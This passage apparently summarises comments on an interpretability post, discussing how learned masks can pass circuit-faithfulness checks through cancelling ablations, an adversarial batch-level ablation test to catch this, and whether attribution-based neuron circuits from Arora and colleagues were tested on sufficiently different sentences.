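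To stop the mask from doing this, another reply proposes letting an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate. If two nodes outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to the correct answer's lead, ablating both leaves the lead unchanged, so the circuit gets a good score. The adversary would ablate only the first, and the lead would fall by 3. The circuit passes only if it works for every such choice, or at least for the worst one the adversary can find. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each prompt.

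The commenter suspects that the same kind of cancellation may affect recent work on neuron circuits, but has not checked. According to the post, circuits based on attribution should be more faithful than learned masks, because attribution does not directly optimise the score used to judge them. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons by attribution and tested them on new sentences, which makes cancellation less likely. But the new sentences followed the same patterns as those used to choose the neurons, so the test would not have detected a circuit that works only on those patterns.
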